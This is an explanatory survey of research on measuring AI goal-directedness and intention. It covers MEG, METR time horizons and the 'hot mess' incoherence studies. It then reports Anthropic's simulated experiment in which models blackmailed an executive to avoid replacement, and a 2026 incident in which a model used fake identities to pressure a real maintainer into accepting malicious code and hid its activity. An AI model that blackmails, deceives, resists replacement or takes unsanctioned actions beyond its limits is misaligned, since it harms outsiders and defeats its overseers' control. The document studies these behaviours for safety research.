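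An earlier measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), doesn't need an estimate of ability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases MEG on Dennett's intentional stance and defines it as how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and runs towards it 80% of the time. To calculate MEG, a researcher first proposes a goal, here getting the cheese. The next step is to write down a range of predictions, one for every success rate that a creature with this goal could have. Each prediction is otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and the success rate. The researcher then takes the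 prediction that fits best and compares it with pure guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log m(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here s is where the cheese is, d is the direction the mouse takes, m is one of the predictions and n is the number of options. The best prediction for this mouse gives it an 80% chance of running towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, and a coin toss gets log ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. For a task with several decisions, the formula adds up the gain from each.

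A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the cheese's location perfectly predicts the mouse's movements. It gets this score without ever eating the cheese, so MEG does not measure skill. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they leave this out for simplicity.

Ability still affects the result, as a few more example mice show. The last column gives the result of the formula from Everitt and colleagues, with the chance of reaching the cheese as the score.

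| Mouse | Reaches the cheese | MEG | Everitt formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good nose, always follows it | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Poor nose, always follows it | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Good nose, but picks a side at random two times in five | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Good nose, always runs away | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

The second and third mice behave alike, so MEG can't distinguish the one that tries and fails from the one that is only half interested. Everitt and colleagues criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for failing to separate goal-directedness from ability. They could distinguish the two mice because they would first test each mouse's sense of smell.

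On the other hand, researchers can use MEG to look for goals that nobody assigned. They can calculate it for a class of possible goals and see whether any of them predicts the system's behaviour well. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects is trying to influence users' preferences in an unknown direction. The result depends on which goals the class includes. If it includes every conceivable goal, one of them will fit any predictable behaviour, just as some utility function fits Shah's twitching robot.

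MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is zero for any outcome a system cannot affect. A weather-forecasting program may predict rain perfectly, but its MEG for making it rain is zero. MEG therefore depends partly on a system's affordances, and the same program could have a higher MEG if someone connected it to cloud-seeding equipment.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The measure does not separate a model's ability from its use of that ability.

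METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, or relies on estimates where it has no reliable times. It then combines the AI model with a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

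$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For a horizon of two hours and a k of 1, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

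| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that by November 2026 models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Growth has also sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold when they double every seven months.

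### Ability and persistence in one number

Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and to improvements in adapting to mistakes, reasoning and using tools. Adapting to mistakes takes some persistence as well as skill, because an agent has to keep working after its first attempt fails.

The horizon can't separate goal-directedness from ability. Consider two imaginary agents that each face 100-step tasks. The first never gives up, but it gets each step right only 99.3% of the time and can't recover from an error. Its chance of success is 0.993 to the power of 100, or about one half, and only more skill would raise it. The second never makes an error, but half the time it stops early and reports that it has finished, so it would improve only if it were more persistent. Both succeed on half of these tasks, so tasks of this length would give them the same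 horizon.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether success falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay over time. It would for an agent that runs the same risk of failure at every step. If a real agent that completes half of two-hour tasks followed this pattern, it would complete 25% of four-hour tasks and 80% of tasks lasting about 39 minutes. Flagging effort would then not be needed to explain failure on long tasks, because a longer task has more steps at which the agent can fail.

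Testing each step individually, as Everitt and colleagues did with blocks, could distinguish the two agents. But METR deliberately chooses tasks that don't divide into independent pieces. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Because the parts of such a task depend on each other, it is a good test of whether an agent can do sustained work, but it also makes it hard to find out what a failing agent could have done.

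METR also looks for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and its reviewers can change the result. An agent's ingenuity and persistence in pursuing a good score may therefore shorten its measured horizon.

On the capacity-centred view, a single measure that combines ability and goal-directedness may be good enough. Someone who wants to know what a criminal could do with an agent needs to know whether it finishes the job, whatever the reason. On the agency-centred view, it matters a great deal whether the agent has become more skilful or more persistent, and a longer horizon could result from either.

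### How firm the 2026 figures are

The newest horizons are less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and few long ones remained to test it. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for the new set are estimates.

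*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis later that month by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), varied how the calculation treats human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. A consistent error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. People, like models, can fail because they lack skill or because they give up, so the human side of the comparison also combines ability and persistence.

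*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal multiples of the time horizon represent equal progress. It reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So it is risky to infer a sudden gain in skill or persistence from a jump in the horizon.

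A larger doubt is whether the test results hold for work outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, as Faisal reports. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios should be treated with caution, since the estimates on METR's scale were extrapolated from other benchmarks. But a gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while an employee's request may depend on conversations the model had no access to.

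In its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that no program can score. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. A poor design could mean that the model lacks judgement, or that it settled for its first passable idea, as Gemini 1.5 Pro settled for one measurement. Researchers could start to distinguish these explanations by giving the same model several finished designs and asking only which one is best.

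## The "hot mess" study: do more capable models pursue goals more consistently?

An agent that fails half the time may make the same mistake each time it fails or a different one. Its success rate doesn't show which, but the agency-centred view depends on the difference, because a system that pursues a wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction. In a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that the usual fear of superintelligence assumes a system that is both far more intelligent than people and "supercoherent", meaning that it pursues its goal more consistently than any person or institution does. Yet people, apparently the most intelligent animals, often change their minds and undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein therefore proposed the opposite, that the more intelligent an agent is, the more of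 a "hot mess" it tends to be.

### A survey of 14 researchers

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, judging how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell either group the hypothesis.

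Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the entities that one group judged more intelligent tended to be those the other group judged less coherent. The models were judged far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence.

The study is weak evidence about machines, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot experiment. It records the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds, who largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Some may have judged how simple an entity's goals are, and others how efficiently it pursues them. A thermostat has one simple goal, while a large company may pursue hundreds of complicated ones efficiently. Observers may also mistake plans they can't follow for confusion. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people don't understand.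 The choice of institutions could also have skewed the results. Organisations that are neither clever nor well run seldom become famous, so a list of famous ones could show a trade-off between the two qualities that doesn't exist among organisations in general.

Even if more capable systems are less coherent, they may be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly a system's ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. As a hypothetical example, if ability rose from 10 to 100 while that share fell from 80% to 40%, effectiveness would rise from 8 to 40.

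### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the authors. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same mistake each time, and variance, which is different mistakes at different times. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast has bias. A clock that is right on average but wrong by a different amount whenever someone looks at it has variance. The two parts add up to the total error, and error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

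$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} \qquad\qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_q \text{Variance}(q)}{\sum_q \text{Error}(q)}$$

The sums run over all the questions q in a test. A result of 0 means the model's errors are entirely consistent, and 1 means they are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose an older model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.03. Its total error is 0.12, so its error-incoherence is 0.03 / 0.12, or 25%. A newer model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02, so its total error is 0.03 and its error-incoherence is 67%. The newer model is much more incoherent by this measure, even though its total error is a quarter as large and its variance is a third lower. Its users would find it both more accurate and more consistent. The percentage rose only because bias fell faster than variance. A rise in error-incoherence therefore means that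 variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error, which doesn't show that a model has become more erratic.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They were leading reasoning models when the team did the research in the summer of 2025. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times.

| Task | What the model does | What counts as an error |
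|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science or general knowledge | A wrong choice |
| SWE-bench | Works as an agent to fix faults in real software | Code that fails automatic tests |
| Safety questions | Chooses how it would respond to, for example, being disconnected | A choice other than the one labelled safe |
| Synthetic task | Imitates a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface | Ending away from that point |

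For the synthetic task, the team trained their own small networks. They also asked the safety questions without answer options and measured how much the wording and content of the replies varied.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

In the study's clearest result, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with length across the tasks and leading models they tested. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. In an extreme case chosen for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 kept switching between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

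Models reason longer about harder questions, so the pattern might come from difficulty rather than from reasoning. To check this, the researchers divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. However, some questions may have only one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can. If so, even this comparison would partly reflect the questions. A model may also reason longer because it is already undecided, in which case the inconsistency would cause the length.

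Two other results fit that last explanation. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Claude Sonnet 4. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and found that reasoning made each model's errors more alike. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Agreement rose for both models on all five sets of problems.

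Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, not long reasoning with short, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they count against the idea that reasoning in itself makes a model's behaviour less consistent. A model that reasons tends to settle on an answer, right or wrong, and the unusually long attempts may be the ones where it doesn't.

Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as an agent deleting a database.

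### Larger models

The results for model size pointed in different directions.

| Models and task | Error-incoherence in larger models |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Fell |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Tended to rise, but with much noise |
| Gemma 3, hardest MMLU questions | Tended to rise |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | Did not rise |
| Networks trained on the synthetic task | Rose |

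In the synthetic task, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. The opposite order would be more worrying, because it would produce a skilled system with the wrong objective. But a small network that consistently stops short of the lowest point may be unable to work out the next step, rather than have the wrong objective. The training examples also all led to the same target, so the networks had little chance to learn a different one.

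The method of scoring may explain much of the rise on hard multiple-choice questions. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the original study's code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options:

| How the nine answers were spread | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 100% |
| One correct, eight giving the same wrong answer | 12.5% |
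| Four correct, the rest split three and two between the wrong options | 99.7% |
| Three for each option, as if at random | 94% |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, slightly worse than one that answers at random, because the calculation treats a model's most common answer as almost its whole position. If that answer is correct, bias disappears and any mistake counts as variance.

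For a whole test, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. On a test with two questions and nine attempts at each, a weak model might give the same wrong answer to the first question every time and get the second wrong once, so its score would be 1/10, or 10%. A stronger model might always get the first question right and also get the second wrong once. Its score would be 1/1, or 100%, even though both models departed from their usual answer exactly once.

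Hägele and colleagues found similar trends when they split error another way, using the Brier score, which squares the difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. But that method would give the models in the first two rows of the table 89% and 11%, so it has much the same problem.

Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures of consistency, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families was more consistent than the smallest on all four measures. This is better evidence about how erratic the models are, though part of the improvement comes from accuracy, since correct answers always agree. This criticism applies less to the finding about longer reasoning, because the longer and shorter answers to each question were about equally accurate. The difference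 in error-incoherence therefore suggests that the longer answers were more scattered.

### Accidents or wrong goals

In a blog post on the study, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained into the system. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that a system might still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it, so they think researchers should focus relatively more on reward hacking and on how developers specify goals.

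Their tasks had clear right answers and left little room for this second problem. The study also couldn't detect a hidden goal. A model that behaved well whenever researchers tested it would make few errors in the tests, and researchers could learn nothing from the composition of those errors about what it might do later. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't confidently measure hidden objectives or open-ended goals.

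Early critics also objected to the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used without a qualifier. In ordinary use, it suggests a confused system that can't pursue a goal. In the technical sense, a broken program that answers B to every question is perfectly coherent. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors as well as possible, by choosing at random, would look thoroughly incoherent if each move were scored against a single right one. The researchers accepted that the term had caused confusion and adopted "error-incoherence". They also revised the blog post, which now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as "inconsistent", but kept the conclusion about accidents.

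Other critics doubt that inconsistency offers much protection. People are inconsistent too, but they have built cities and driven other species to extinction. A system that reliably gets results is dangerous even without the perfectly consistent preferences that coherence theorems describe. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to remove any inconsistency that prevents agents from finishing their work. In a July 2026 incident discussed later, agents kept pursuing a goal for days.

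The best reply is that inconsistent systems would have difficulty working together. If one copy of a model pursues a harmful goal today and another copy pursues a different one tomorrow, their efforts are less likely to add up to a takeover. This is reassuring about plans that take months and need many copies, but less so about harm that a single agent can do in an afternoon. If one run in 100,000 went badly wrong, a company carrying out ten million runs a day would have 100 such failures daily, whether or not they had anything in common.

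How to prevent such failures depends on what causes them. The online essay *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of an earlier instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to look for information in the block-stacking tests when it decided not to measure again. The essay proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the agent acts. If the agent then behaves properly, it had probably lost track of the instruction. If not, researchers could prompt it to ask for more information. Only failures that persist after both steps would point to a problem with its values. The essay predicts that most would not persist, but it reports no results.

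### Tests on newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 chat models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. They wrote 175 short questions designed to give a consistent agent little reason to contradict itself. For example, they asked whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back, and what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. Each model answered each question 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. On average, the chat models took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The share of questions on which all 20 answers were compatible ranged from 71% to 94% across models.

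Models that researchers had trained to misbehave were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. When asked who it was, it described itself in five incompatible ways. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with bad goals, but this one seems to have no stable goals. Narrow training may be the cause, rather than the misbehaviour itself. When Graham and colleagues trained models to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored the models' consistency.

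These tests measured models' answers rather than their actions, and agents have been slower to become dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents and found that two years of gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their definition of reliability includes behaving consistently, coping with changed conditions and predicting one's own failures. To measure consistency of outcome, they ran each task several times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds nine times out of ten.

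Evidence about preferences is also mixed. Graham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who gave models thousands of choices between two options and found that a single scale of value fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. That looks like the growing consistency that some writers on AI risk expect. But in 2026 Elena Ajayi and colleagues found that models at every level of ability often fail a simple check, which is that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

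Sohl-Dickstein argued in a 2023 essay that if AI systems began to grow more coherent as they grew more intelligent, people should worry more about systems that single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal. Larger models now contradict themselves less on exam questions, but a model can give the same answer every time without pursuing any goal beyond answering the question.

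## Blackmail in a simulation and attacks in a real test: can a model intend harm?

Consistent behaviour doesn't show what a model is trying to do. A model that blackmails someone in every run of a test might be trying to stay switched on, to finish its work, or to continue a story in the direction it seems to be heading. Each explanation predicts different behaviour when circumstances change, so researchers can ask which as-if intention best predicts what the model does without settling whether it has intentions in any fuller sense.

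### A test for intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason for its action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In their example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. She wouldn't bother if she knew they would grow whatever she did, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

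In simplified form, the agent intends outcome o with action a if there is some alternative action a′ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ o\ \text{guaranteed}]$$

U is how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards, and 𝔼 averages over possible outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy plants are worth 10 to Alice and the effort of watering them subtracts 1. Watering gives her 9, while staying in her chair gives her 0 because the plants die. If the plants were guaranteed to grow, staying in her chair would give her 10, which is more than 9, so she intends the growth. Suppose the water also drips onto a neighbour's balcony, which doesn't matter to her. If the balcony were going to get wet anyway, staying in her chair would still give her 0 and she would still water the plants, so the wet balcony is only a side effect.

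Another of the paper's characters, Bob, burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy someone else's car. Under the paper's definition, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. This may seem lenient because the definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. The broader notion of indirect intent includes side effects that a person knows are almost certain.

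Means to a goal count as intended. A robot that resists shutdown so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would have no reason to resist if nobody could switch it off. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect something it values. An earlier formal account gives the same condition for an instrumental goal. When an agent acts for several reasons, Ward and colleagues' full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together remove the need to act.

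Whether someone intends an outcome also depends on their beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill anyone by losing control of the car.

Observers can't easily find out what a model believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. The observer changes the situation so that the outcome is guaranteed, and sees whether the agent acts differently. One program had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the far right, so it had not been running there for the coin. In a conversation where GPT-4's goal was to get the user to say "banana", the model stopped steering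 the conversation once the user mentioned a banana but carried on after the user mentioned an apple.

In one case from the behavioural test, GPT-4 translated a French text about making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous. Under the test, however, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. The test works only if researchers can guarantee one outcome without changing anything else that affects the model, which is difficult when they have to do it by adding words.

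### Blackmail at an imaginary company

The best-known experiment on harmful behaviour by AI agents is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. The researchers gave language models access to a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the instructions gave the model the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails then revealed that the company was moving to a global strategy, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that would serve the new strategy, and that the same executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to do anything with this information.

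The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario. In an adapted version that they could follow, they used blackmail in 9% and 1% of runs, so confusion alone did not explain why they rarely did so.

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared. This control comes close to the test Ward and colleagues propose, because the model already had what it could have gained through blackmail. The result suggests that the models used blackmail as a means to an end, rather than exploiting any secret they came across.

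The rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real office. The researchers had given the model obvious leverage and closed off most of the harmless ways to keep its job. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

Whether a model takes the scenario seriously also matters. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed people only because it recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else in a run, such as how closely the model read the emails, could have affected both what it said about the situation and what it did.

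The difference between 55.1% and 6.5% also makes later drops in the blackmail rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model blackmails at the same rate as Claude Opus 4 in each situation. If it says that it is in a test in 10% of runs, its overall blackmail rate is 0.9 × 55.1% + 0.1 × 6.5%, or about 50%. If it says so in 90% of runs, the rate falls to about 11%. A company could report that blackmail had fallen by more than three-quarters when the model had only become better at spotting tests.

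Anthropic has since reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards do not resort to blackmail in this experiment. Better training may explain this, but the models may also be detecting that they are in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent being in a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often in some evaluations. The blackmail scenario has also become famous, so newer models' training data probably includes descriptions of it.

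### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, a model's targets in a cybersecurity test turned out to be real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents exceeded the limits of the test in ten of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

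In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created false identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the model tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and kept going. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

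AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so Mythos 5 did not break out of its test environment. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Some tasks contained mistakes that seemed to leave the agent no permitted way to succeed. Those mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent went beyond what was permitted even though it had the instructions it needed. No one had told it to deceive people or expressly forbidden it to.

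The test from Ward and colleagues helps to separate what Mythos 5 intended, in the as-if sense, from what merely resulted from its actions. If the maintainer had been certain to approve the code, the model would have had no reason to invent people who asked for approval, so the deception was an intended means. The model also intended to get the code into the project, because it was looking for a route to the hidden data. Any distress to the maintainer was a side effect, like the car that burned along with Bob's garage.

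But the model had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If it thought the maintainer was a fictional character, it resembles Louis, who did not know whom he was running over. If it knew the maintainer was real, it resembles Bob. In August, AISI said it could not yet tell to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

### Replaying the attack

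To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at AISI without an internet connection. A long task can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the model periodically writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced wording such as "persona" with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet connection was real. Another AI system simulated the results of whatever the model did next.

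With about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of bounds more than half the time when the researchers asked it separately. But with all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Preparing for another attack counted as continuing, as did carrying one out.

This is informative because the model excused the attack by saying that its targets were simulated. If that had been its reason for thinking the attack acceptable, evidence to the contrary should have stopped it at least sometimes. However, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer after every turn in the runs with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 replied more often that the maintainer was simulated the longer it worked. So it may not have held a steady belief that it was attacking a real person, and it seems to have lost track of that fact when it interfered with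 the task.

An explicit instruction worked much better than information about who would get hurt. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs, so it was able to stop. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but it is clearly lower than before.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. They collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers often use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date as suspicious because the year was 2026, which was correct. The researchers found no clearly bad argument for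 thinking the maintainer was real. Less capable Claude models gave fewer bad arguments than Mythos 5, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

The researchers hypothesise that training rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that made completion seem acceptable. They had no access to the details of its training. They also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Comparing what the model did with what it said when asked does not depend on that reasoning.

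Other models showed the same gap, although less often. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

### Could not, would not, or knew it was a test

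The replays all began after Mythos 5 had started its attack. To see how often models would start an attack themselves, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 new hacking challenges, also entirely simulated. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge by permitted means. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

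| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
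| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but they are not equally safe. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, such as being unable to set up an account. Its low score reflects limited capability, so it might attack if someone removed those obstacles, and its successor might attack if it could get around them. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or beyond its instructions, which looks more like a difference in propensity. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because it reached its text length limit before the test ended in 153 of 200 runs.

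The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is very unlikely to reflect a loss of ability. A developer can evidently produce a model that is good at hacking but rarely attacks outsiders in tests like these. But Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's three models also attacked more often as they became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues think that growing ability may partly explain this, because a more capable model meets fewer practical obstacles. The same tendency can therefore be harmless in a weak model and dangerous in a stronger one.

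According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that the task might be a test of its conduct. The newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often.

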